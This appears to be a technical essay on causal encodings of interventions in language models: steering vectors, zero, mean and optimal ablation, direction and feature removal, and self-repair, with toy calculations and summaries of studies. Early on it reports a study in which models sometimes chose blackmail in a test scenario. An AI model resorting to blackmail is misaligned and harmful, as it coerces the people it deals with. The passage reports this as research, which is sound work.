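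Confusing conditioning with intervention can mislead a system that acts on its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. In records of the expert's choices, the expert always gets the prize. A model that learns from these records without seeing where the prize is will choose a box at random. If it then conditions on its own choice, it predicts a prize with probability 1. Treating the choice as an intervention gives the correct probability, ½. The two calculations agree if the model can see where the prize is, as they do for later tokens once the prompt is fixed.

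For a language model, the kernel for forced tokens describes what the model writes next, including any mistakes. If a forced opening names the wrong box and the model then describes a prize, the kernel correctly gives that text a high probability, but it contains no information about the actual box.

The choice of forced words matters even when the prompt and all earlier text are fixed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into models' written reasoning in a scenario where the models sometimes decide to commit blackmail. They wrote some sentences by hand or took them from other reasoning texts, and obtained the rest by sampling many continuations from the same point and keeping sentences with the intended meaning. Handwritten sentences changed the blackmail rate only slightly, while resampled ones had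 much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The reasoning next to the insertion showed no effect for 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones.

This gap comes from Q, since forcing and conditioning agree here. A handwritten sentence puts all of Q's weight on words the model would be unlikely to produce at that point. Resampling draws from the model's own distribution, restricted to sentences with the right meaning, which amounts to conditioning on the next sentence having that meaning. A weak response to a handwritten expression of doubt is therefore poor evidence that doubt has little influence on the model's ordinary reasoning.

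## Activation steering: a change that depends on the current activation

Replacing a prompt cuts no causal link inside the model, because nothing in the model causes the prompt. Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation, so the steered activation still depends on its original causes, including the prompt. This dependence is awkward to represent in a causal space, where an intervention on the coordinates in U draws their new values independently of everything outside U.

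In the toy network, steering replaces H = 2X − 1 with H′ = H + 2, so the activation is 3 for prompt 1 and 1 for prompt 0. As before, the output is 1 with probability 0.953 for prompt 1, 0.731 for prompt 0, and 0.930 on average. A correct encoding must give these figures both when we select runs by their prompt and when we set the prompt after steering. The derivations from here to the experiments on real models start from the published definitions but do not appear in the literature.

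### Three attempts at an encoding

The obvious choice is U = {H}, with Q as the distribution of steered activations: 3 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. Equation 1 gives

P(Y = 1) = 0.9 × sigmoid(3) + 0.1 × sigmoid(1) ≈ 0.930,

which is the right average. But Q draws H independently of the prompt, so prompt 0 gets the activation 3 in nine runs out of ten. Both prompts end up with 0.930.

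Adding the prompt to U partly fixes this. Let U = {X, H}, and let Q give the pair (1, 3) probability 0.9 and the pair (0, 1) probability 0.1. Among runs with prompt 0, the output is now 1 with probability 0.731. But a trivial L contains no link from X to H, so H keeps its overall distribution when someone sets the prompt, and Equation 2 again gives a probability of 0.930 that the output is 1 for either prompt.

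L must also encode how the activation depends on the prompt, so let L_X(x, ·) place the activation at 2x + 1. After steering, setting the prompt to x then makes the output 1 with probability sigmoid(2x + 1), as it should.

| Encoding | Average | Among runs with prompt 0 | After setting the prompt to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = {H} | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| U = {X, H}, trivial L | 0.930 | 0.731 | 0.930 |
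| U = {X, H}, L_X sends x to 2x + 1 | 0.930 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Correct values | 0.930 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

Park and Zhou's definition of an intervention has no L, so it can get no further than the second row.

L also needs a kernel for setting H. Writing a value into the activation doesn't change the prompt, so under L_H the prompt is still 1 with probability 0.9. The conditional distributions of Q give the wrong kernel because, under Q, an activation of 1 occurs only with prompt 0. Using them would imply that writing 1 into the activation changes the prompt to 0. Q alone doesn't determine L, so the modeller also has to know which coordinate the network computes first.

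### A local edit that involves everything upstream

Park and colleagues prove a lemma that coordinates outside U no longer affect those inside after an intervention on U. U must therefore contain the prompt and every other coordinate that still affects H in the steered network, directly or indirectly. Suppose the network has another layer G between the prompt and H, and U contains only H and its direct cause G. By the lemma, this encoding removes the prompt's effect on both G and H, even though steering H leaves the prompt's effect on G unchanged. If a causal space has one coordinate per layer, U must contain the prompt and the first twelve layers when we steer at layer 12.

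Generating text makes U larger still. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define steering as an addition at every position in the text:

r̃ᵢ = F(r̃_<i, s̃ᵢ) + λv.

Here r̃ᵢ is the steered activation at position i, r̃_<i are the steered activations before it, s̃ᵢ is the current token, v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. Each generated token influences the activations after it, so all the output tokens except the last belong to U. Q must then include the distribution of nearly all the text the steered model writes, which is usually what the researcher wanted to find out.

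When a later activation depends on an earlier token, we can't compute the effect of steering both positions by shifting activations recorded in ordinary runs. Suppose the toy network writes a second token, which is 1 with probability sigmoid(H₂), where H₂ = 2X − 1 + Y. Adding 2 to both activations as the network runs makes the second token 1 with probability 0.967. Adding 2 to both activations in logs of ordinary runs gives 0.954, because the first tokens Y in those logs come from the unsteered network. We should instead intervene one position at a time. We steer the first activation, compute the new causal space, take the distribution of the second activation from it, and shift that distribution.

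The same edit is much shorter when written as F_H + 2, one of Geiger and colleagues' interventionals. This description leaves out the distribution of prompts, which Q includes. If half the prompts were 1, the same steering vector would require a different Q, and the average would be 0.842.

The modeller can avoid the large U by treating the added amount as a coordinate D, as before, and setting it to 2. Nothing is upstream of D, so U = {D} is enough, and the three correct probabilities follow without any L. However, the modeller must plan for steering in advance and supply kernels for every value of D. For a trained model this is easy, because the program that adds the vector can compute them, and using D is probably the more practical choice. But the rule for interventions then contributes very little, because the kernels already contain the effect of steering.

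### When the encoding is exact

The third encoding works for more than the toy network. Take any structural causal model without cycles and with independent noise terms, and replace the mechanism of H. Let U consist of H and everything upstream of it in the edited model. Let Q be the distribution of U in the edited model, and let L_V be its distribution there once someone sets the coordinates in V. Equation 2 then gives exactly the kernels of the edited model, for the following reasons:

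1. Set the coordinates in any set S to chosen values. Every cause of a coordinate in U is also in U, so the values in U depend only on their own noise and on the values set inside U. Their distribution is L_{S∩U}.
2. The coordinates outside U keep their old equations. They depend on the values in U, the values set outside U and their own noise.
3. Because the noise terms are independent, the values in U carry no information about the noise outside U. It therefore makes no difference whether U reached these values through its own mechanisms or someone put them there. In both cases the whole system has the distribution K_{S∪U}.
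4. Averaging K_{S∪U} over the values drawn from L_{S∩U} gives equation 2. If S is empty, the result is equation 1.

The third step fails if something outside the model affects both U and the rest. Suppose a company adds one of two hidden system prompts, chosen by a fair coin C, and an outside tester models only the activation H and the output Y. The activation is H = 2C − 1. The probability that Y = 1 is sigmoid(H) if C = 1 and sigmoid(−H) if C = 0, so in ordinary runs this probability is always 0.731. Adding 2 to the activation changes it to 0.953 when C = 1 and 0.269 when C = 0, an average of 0.611. But if the tester sets H to any value h, the average is ½ sigmoid(h) + ½ sigmoid(−h) = 0.5. The rule with U = {H} therefore predicts 0.5 for every Q.

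This U already contains every modelled coordinate upstream of H. The tester could add Y to U and choose a Q that gives 0.611, but they would have to know that value first. The remedy is to include C in the model instead.

Causal spaces can represent two correlated coordinates without their common cause, which seemed useful for attention heads that read the same prompt. Steering limits this advantage. If we steer head A with U = {A}, the rule draws A independently of head B and destroys their correlation, although neither head causes the other. If the prompt affects the output only through these two heads, we can solve this by using U = {A, B} with the correct joint distribution. Otherwise, the causal space must include the prompt.

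### Steering at strength zero

Adding a vector of zeros changes nothing, which provides a simple test of any encoding. At strength zero, Q is the ordinary distribution of the coordinates in U, and equation 1 becomes

P^do(U,Q)(A) = ∫ P(dω) K_U(ω, A).

This should equal P(A) for every event A, and it does exactly when U is what Park and colleagues call a global source. Setting a source and conditioning on it give the same probabilities, as explained earlier, except possibly on a set of values with probability zero. In symbols, U is a source of A if

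∫_B K_U(ω, A) P(dω) = P(A ∩ B)

for every event B about U. A global source is a source of every event. If U is a global source, taking B as the whole space shows that the measure stays the same. Conversely, if the measure stays the same, then applying the first formula to A ∩ B and using the second axiom of causal spaces gives the second formula.

The model with the hidden system prompt fails the test, since its prediction at strength zero is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.731. The test has to cover events about U and the output together, because checking the output alone can miss a failure. In the first toy network, H copies X, X = 1 for half the prompts, and Y = 1 has probability 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.3H. If we model only H and Y, steering at strength zero leaves P(Y = 1) at 0.35, as it should, but changes the probability of Y = 1 among runs with H = 1 from 0.6 to 0.5.

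It should cover the kernels too. With U = {X, H} and a trivial L, steering the main toy network at strength zero preserves the whole observational measure, but setting the prompt afterwards gives 0.685 for both prompts instead of the correct 0.269 and 0.731.

An encoding can pass at strength zero and still fail at the strength a researcher uses, because the source condition covers only values that occur in ordinary runs. Suppose again that H = 2C − 1 for a hidden fair coin C, and that the output is 1 with probability sigmoid(H) as long as H is at most 1. When H exceeds 1, a backup route makes the probability 0.5 if C = 1 and leaves it at sigmoid(H) if C = 0. The backup route is never active in ordinary runs, so the encoding with U = {H} passes at strength zero. Adding 2 to H gives a true average output of 0.616, but the encoding predicts 0.729. To detect this kind of failure, a researcher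 can record the steered activations, write each one into a run chosen independently of the run it came from, and compare the outputs with those of the steered runs.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Backup routes of this kind are a practical concern. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often produce activations outside a network's natural distribution. In some of its synthetic examples, the intervention activates a hidden route that produces the behaviour the researcher expected, so the experiment seems to confirm a wrong hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes harmless divergence, in directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious divergence, which activates such a route. The two are hard to tell apart in a real network because nobody knows in advance which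 interventions succeed for the right reason.

Mishra and colleagues prove that steered activations almost never coincide with natural ones. A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, and each prompt gives one activation at each position, so the natural activations are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For randomly initialised weights and smooth activation functions, adding a steering vector to one of these points has probability zero of reaching another, even if the vector is the usual difference between two mean activations. The result still holds after a finite number of training steps. Someone could choose a vector that reaches another prompt's activation at one position, but the two sequences of activations would almost surely differ at the next.

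Mishra and colleagues also tested three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with two steering vectors and ten prompts for each vector. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, one token at a time, succeeded on all the unsteered activations. On steered activations, it found no match even for the first token. When forced to choose the nearest token each time, it usually returned the original prompt.

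The theorem rules out only an exact match between a steered activation and a natural one. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether the two could be so close that later layers process them alike. The theorem also does not cover the rounding of numbers in a real computer, although a test on a model with heavily rounded weights gave similar results.

In the toy network, steering prompt 0 gives the activation 1, which prompt 1 produces without steering. But the pair (0, 1) never occurs in ordinary runs, because the network assigns one activation to each prompt. Every deterministic network does this, so when U contains the prompt, every shift produces pairs that have probability zero under P. Effects conditional on these pairs are undefined, and ordinary logs contain no information about K_U at them, so a researcher has to steer the model and observe the output.

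### How large the added vectors are

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering vectors with the changes that prompts cause. Shih and colleagues gave a Qwen model examples of verbs changing from present to past tense, and a Llama model examples of translation from English to Spanish. Correct prompts gave each example its right answer, and shuffled prompts put the answers in the wrong places. They built the steering vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts. They then added it at one layer, at the last token of the shuffled prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the right answer on 64 new prompts.

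For comparison, they copied the last token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later one. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of this copying.

| Change at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
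| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Copying the activation that a correct prompt produces had almost no effect. Steering therefore did not work by recreating that activation. The ratios may not be typical, because Shih and colleagues tested only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

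These results affect the choice of Q in two ways. First, Q must specify the strength of the shift. Shifting activations by a natural amount and shifting them 77 times as far are different interventions, and we can infer little about the effect of the large shift from the effect of the small one. Second, Q should keep each activation paired with its own prompt. Copying one activation had little effect because the shuffled prompt still influenced the answer by other routes, such as the activations at earlier positions. In the toy network, the prompt influences the answer only through the activation, which makes U = {H} look better than it would in these models.

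The direction of the vector mattered in Llama, where four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, three of the four had larger effects (0.612 to 0.665) than the steering vector. Two of these came from the differences between activations on correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, and the third was a steering vector for another task. The fourth, a random direction, had an effect of 0.175. A study of a single steering vector therefore needs control vectors of the same length.

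Shih and colleagues contrast this with a much smaller edit. They fine-tuned a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. To flip this bit, they added the difference between the mean activations for its two values, restricted to 16 dimensions, and left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions.

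The added vector depends on the current state, because flipping a bit from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 requires opposite shifts. Q therefore moves each activation towards natural activations for the other state. Shih and colleagues also changed the next move while keeping the edited state, and the model's answer usually changed to match. This second intervention acts on the prompt, which is upstream of the edited activation, so a causal space needs a non-trivial L to represent the experiment.

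On one version of the same task, ordinary steering produced the desired next state in 64.3% of new examples, but at most 13.4% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions of the smaller edit. So two choices of Q can give similar output probabilities but very different activation distributions.

### Straight and curved paths

If natural activations lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" For each day, they averaged the layer-28 activations for questions whose answer was that day. The averages formed a loop, with the days in order.

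A straight line between two days can pass through points that are not close to any day. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre, 0.81 from the nearest days and 1.22 from the farthest.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along either the curve or the straight line between two days, and averaged the results over 16 prompts. Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. They repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages. In these experiments, straight paths sometimes also gave unrelated tokens more probability than any answer of the right kind.

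To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output distributions and calculated the average distance from it along each path. A lower score means more natural outputs.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths scored 2.8 times as high on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were, although the match was weaker for ages than for the other tasks. All four tasks have answers with a known order, and the measurements cover only the next token. It is still unknown whether a trait such as sycophancy has a similar curve.

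In a causal space, each point on either path is a hard intervention on H, even though Wurgaft and colleagues call the method steering. Q puts all its probability on one activation, and the prompt no longer influences that activation. The path, straight or curved, determines which values Q may use. A soft version would move every activation one day along the curve, so that Monday becomes Tuesday and Thursday becomes Friday. The added vector would then differ from prompt to prompt, and the encoding would again need the prompt in U and a link to H in L.

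### Which directions affect the output

Even a large shift has little effect if later layers are insensitive to its direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, examined how much a small added vector v changes the total probability of the tokens that express a concept. To a first approximation, the change is a product of three factors:

σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv).

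J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, so Jv is the approximate change in the logits. The vector r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ_p and the correlation Corr_p weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the steering vector v affects the output overall. The second, responsiveness, is low when the concept's tokens currently have almost none or nearly all of the probability. The third, alignment, measures whether the change in the logits favours those tokens over others.

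For the toy network with v = 2, the product is 2p(1 − p), where p is the current probability that Y = 1. This predicts a rise of 0.393 for both prompts. The actual rises are 0.462 for prompt 0 and 0.222 for prompt 1, so the approximation is poor for a shift of this size.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The output was sensitive to only a few directions. Their median effective number was between 23 and 47, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the dimensions. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, a vector meant to promote a concept could suppress it. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

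Methods for finding a concept also differ in how well they find sensitive directions. Directions computed as the difference between mean activations had 90.4% more capacity than random directions. Directions from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept, had only 37.6% more. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to the sensitive directions, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by 3%.

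This means precision in Q matters much more in some directions than in others. Two choices of Q that differ only in directions to which later layers are insensitive give nearly the same output distribution, however far apart their activations are. Distance from natural activations is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own. The sensitive directions change with the context, and so does the direction that best promotes a concept. The same vector can raise a concept's probability for some prompts and lower it for others, which may leave the average almost unchanged. A study that reports only the vector, its strength and an average effect leaves out the part of Q that describes the prompts.

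## Ablation: removing components, directions and learned features

A steered activation still depends on the prompt, so its encoding needs the prompt in U. The usual kinds of ablation remove this dependence, which makes them easier to encode. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with 0, mean ablation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with the component's output for another, randomly chosen prompt. In the toy network, all three act on U = {H} with a trivial L and differ only in Q. The calculations for this network and the other small examples below follow from the published definitions but are not taken from the literature.

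| Ablation | Q | Probability that Y = 1 | Average divergence from the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | H = 0 | 0.500 | 0.111 |
| Mean | H = 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.041 |
| Resample | H = 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise −1 | 0.685 | 0.083 |

The untouched network gives a probability of 0.685, so removing H lowers the probability by 0.185, raises it by 0.005 or leaves it unchanged, depending on the choice of Q.

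Resampling, the random draw from a fixed distribution described earlier, preserves the average but makes the output independent of the prompt. The last column of the table shows this loss because it compares the two networks prompt by prompt, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only if two distributions are identical. The divergence is about twice as large for resampling as for using the mean.

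When U contains several components, Q must also specify how their replacement values depend on each other. Suppose two heads copy the same fair coin flip and the output is 1 if they agree. Resampling both heads from the same other prompt leaves the output at 1 in every run, but resampling them from two independently drawn prompts makes it 1 only half the time.

### Choosing the replacement

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines a total ablation as one whose replacement value is independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify. A causal space imposes the same condition when U contains only the component. Adding random noise to an activation is only a partial ablation, because the result still depends on the prompt. Counterfactual ablation, which copies the activation from a matched prompt with the relevant words changed, is partial for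 the same reason. Both need the prompt in U, as steering does.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. In nine runs out of ten, resampling the toy network's activation gives prompt 0 an activation of 1, and the network then responds as if the prompt were 1.

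To minimize spoofing, they replace the component with the constant that brings the ablated model's outputs closest to the full model's. In the toy network this constant is 0.776, the same value that had a dormant effect earlier. It is optimal because the divergence is lowest when the ablated output probability equals the full network's average of 0.685. A random replacement cannot do better, because its expected loss is an average of the losses for single values and so cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

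They tested this on GPT-2 small with indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. On this account, most of the damage measured with the older methods came from spoofing.

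The choice also affects which components seem to matter together. Researchers test a circuit, a set of components that they believe produces a behaviour, by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson compared circuits found by hand with circuits found by an algorithm. Under the older methods, the algorithm found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the manual one for the same task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss.

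Optimal ablation measures how well the model could perform without the information that the component carries. The result depends on the prompts and the measure of loss. For example, if half the toy network's prompts were 1, the mean and the optimal constant would both be 0, so zero ablation would be optimal too. The best constants also depend on which components are ablated together, so researchers have to refit them for each candidate circuit.

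Later studies use different ablation methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation and writes it as a do-operation that sets each unit to its average activation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also uses the mean, but notes that this can push a model outside its normal range and remove variation that the model relies on. Drawing replacements from the whole training distribution was a much harder test for its circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* runs its main experiments with zero ablation and repeats them with mean ablation.

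Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose worked examples teach a model to give sums that are one too high. Ablating the attention heads responsible made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value specific to each prompt. Such agreement should be checked rather than assumed for every circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this by keeping its sets of heads fixed and measuring how the reported effect changes with the replacement.

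### Removing a direction

The thing a researcher wants to remove is often a direction in activation space to which many neurons contribute. To remove a direction u of length 1 from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

Take two neurons and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). After the removal, the neurons have the values

h₁′ = 0.64h₁ − 0.48h₂ and h₂′ = −0.48h₁ + 0.36h₂.

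Each still depends on the prompt through the old values, so the change is soft in the neuron coordinates. We can rotate the axes so that one lies along u. The new coordinates are then a = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ along u and b = −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ perpendicular to it.

| | Neurons before | Neurons after | (a, b) before | (a, b) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (5, 0) | (3.2, −2.4) | (3, −4) | (0, −4) |
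| Prompt 2 | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |

In the rotated coordinates, removing the direction sets a to 0 and leaves b unchanged, so it is a hard intervention. The encoding is also much shorter, since U = {a} is enough and Q puts all its weight on 0. With neurons as coordinates, U has to contain the prompt and both neurons, and L has to keep the links between them. Later layers may write the same direction into the residual stream again, so keeping it out requires adding one such coordinate to U for each layer.

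Ablation also requires choosing a replacement value. The value of a is 2 on one prompt and 3 on the other, so setting it to 0 takes it outside its usual range. If the prompts are equally common, mean ablation would set a to 2.5 instead, giving the neurons the values (4.7, −0.4) and (2.3, 1.4) on the two prompts.

The modeller also has to decide what stays fixed. Suppose the coordinates are a and h₂ instead of a and b. Setting a to 0 while holding h₂ fixed turns (5, 0) into (0, 0) instead of (3.2, −2.4). Both operations remove the activation's component along u, but they give later layers different inputs. The usual formula holds fixed the coordinate at right angles to u, a choice based on geometry rather than on knowledge of how the model computes.

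### More features than dimensions

Rotation works because it replaces two coordinates with two others. Many researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Each feature has a direction and a strength, and there are usually many more features than neurons.

Adding u to the two neuron axes gives three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If a feature's strength is the component of the activation along its direction, then the activation (5, 0) has strengths 5, 0 and 3. Removing u changes them to 3.2, −2.4 and 0. The first two strengths change only because all three are computed from the same two numbers.

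A causal space cannot use these strengths as its coordinates. It would need a kernel for every combination of values, including 0 on both neuron axes and 1 along u, and by the second axiom the coordinates would have to take those values with certainty. But no activation has these strengths, since an activation that is 0 on both neuron axes is also 0 along u. Park and colleagues require a product space to exclude such constraints, which are arithmetic rather than causal.

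Geiger and colleagues give sparse autoencoder features as an example of quantities that overlap across neurons. They treat feature learning as a bijective translation, meaning that each setting of the new variables matches exactly one setting of the old ones, and vice versa. A rotation is bijective, but describing a two-dimensional space with three freely adjustable feature strengths is not.

One repair is to add the features as extra coordinates. An encoder reads the activation H and computes strengths F₁, F₂ and F₃, along with an error E for whatever the features miss. A decoder then builds the activation that later layers receive:

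H′ = F₁d₁ + F₂d₂ + F₃d₃ + E,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the feature directions. This is a structural causal model without cycles, so it generates a valid causal space with all its kernels. Anyone can now set the strengths to 0, 0 and 1, and the later layers receive (0.6, 0.8).

This repair assumes that the encoder divides activations among features correctly. The activation (0.6, 0.8) could have feature strengths 0, 0 and 1, or 0.6, 0.8 and 0. Both versions rebuild it exactly, so we cannot tell from the model's ordinary behaviour which is right. If the output is 1 with probability sigmoid(h₁ + h₂), ablating the third feature lowers that probability from 0.802 to 0.5 in the first version and leaves it unchanged in the second. Training a sparse autoencoder to use few features favours the first version because its description is shorter, but this is not evidence about what later layers use.

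It must also assume that the error contains nothing relevant. Suppose the encoder gives the third feature a strength of 0.9, leaving (0.06, 0.08) in the error. Ablating the feature then leaves a tenth of the component along its direction, so the output probability is 0.535 instead of 0.5.

Finally, the new coordinates record the feature strengths someone set, which may differ from those the encoder would compute from the resulting activation. For example, setting the strengths to 0.6, 0.8 and 1 produces the activation (1.2, 1.6), which an encoder that favours few features would encode as 0, 0 and 2. The kernels are exact for the model with the autoencoder built in, but a claim about the original model needs the further assumption that its own layers respect the same division.

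The modeller can avoid these assumptions by keeping the whole activation as one coordinate and encoding each removal through Q and L, as with steering. Individual features then no longer have kernels, and the result of removing several in succession can depend on the order. For example, starting from (5, 0), removing (1, 0) and then u gives (0, 0), but removing u first and then (1, 0) gives (0, −2.4), which again has a component along u. Using neurons as the units, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does, avoids the problem because each neuron can take any value regardless of the others.

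### Backup components

Suppose components A and B are both normally 1, and an output Y is 1 if either of them is. Setting either component to 0 leaves Y at 1, but setting both to 0 changes Y to 0. Each ablation has a dormant effect, one that appears only in combination with another intervention. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looks for such OR gates, along with AND gates and sums, in the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small. The OR gates it finds usually connect functions in nearby layers.

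B might instead be a standby that turns on only when A fails, so that B = 0 in ordinary runs and B = 1 once someone sets A to 0. Ablating A, B or both gives the same Y as in the redundant design. But the two designs differ in the kernel for setting A, because setting A has an active effect on the event B = 1 only if B is a standby. A researcher therefore has to record B as well as Y to tell plain redundancy from self-repair.

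Patching in both directions can reveal plain redundancy. Let both A and B copy the prompt. Copying A's value from a run with prompt 0 into a run with prompt 1 does nothing, since B is still 1. But copying A's value from a run with prompt 1 into a run with prompt 0 changes Y from 0 to 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between such results an interaction effect. It compares four runs:

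INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

Here a and a′ are the two prompts, M is the component, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output for prompt a when the component takes its value from prompt a′. For the OR gate this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Restoring the activation of one important attention head in GPT-2 small raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.575, while removing it lowered that preference by only 0.294.

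A standby is harder to find, because B is 0 for both prompts and patching it alone changes nothing in either direction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, derivative and single-ablation effect, so no score based on these can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires removing the main component first.

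### How much models repair themselves

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave an early measurement of self-repair beyond a single narrow task. They resampled one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. When the resampled layer was a middle one, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network, which ruled out an earlier suggestion that dropout causes the repair.

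In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary training text. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct token, with the fall in that logit when they resampled the head. If a head adds 0.5 but resampling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's direct effect. Averaging over prompts can therefore understate an effect for some prompts and hide a reversal for others.

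Layer normalisation does part of the repair without any backup component. It divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before the model computes logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division magnifies everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

The size of this contribution depends on Q. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The rescaling magnified the remaining signals on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. In another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit although the head had been increasing that logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed, and warn that some apparent self-repair may result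 from pushing a model into states that did not occur in training.

Rescaling does not account for the backups in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, where three "name mover" heads produce much of the model's preference for the right name. Gong and colleagues measured this preference as the difference between two logits. Removing the three heads lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads lowered the preference by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each head alone. Holding the backups at their ordinary outputs after removing the name movers lowered the preference by a further 0.57, which is evidence that the backups' response compensates for part of the loss.

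To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In a random pair of one known backup and one other head, this method ranked the backup higher 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method using only the intact model. When they held the normalisation fixed, its score rose to 98.3%. Removing other sets of three heads with similar overall effects did not expose the backups. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

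Some heads labelled "backup" behave differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in the same circuit by replacing their activations with those from prompts in which no name repeats. After they removed the name movers, one backup head's effect on the right answer grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another's changed from −0.36 to 0.24. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had nearly the same effect as before. These three seem more like heads that work alongside the name movers than heads that take over when the name movers are removed. The two studies used different replacement values and measures, so their results for individual heads need not match.

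Groups of components can also change their role. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise this preference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is ablated. This is a problem for completeness tests, which assume that ablating a good circuit should do about as much damage as ablating everything.

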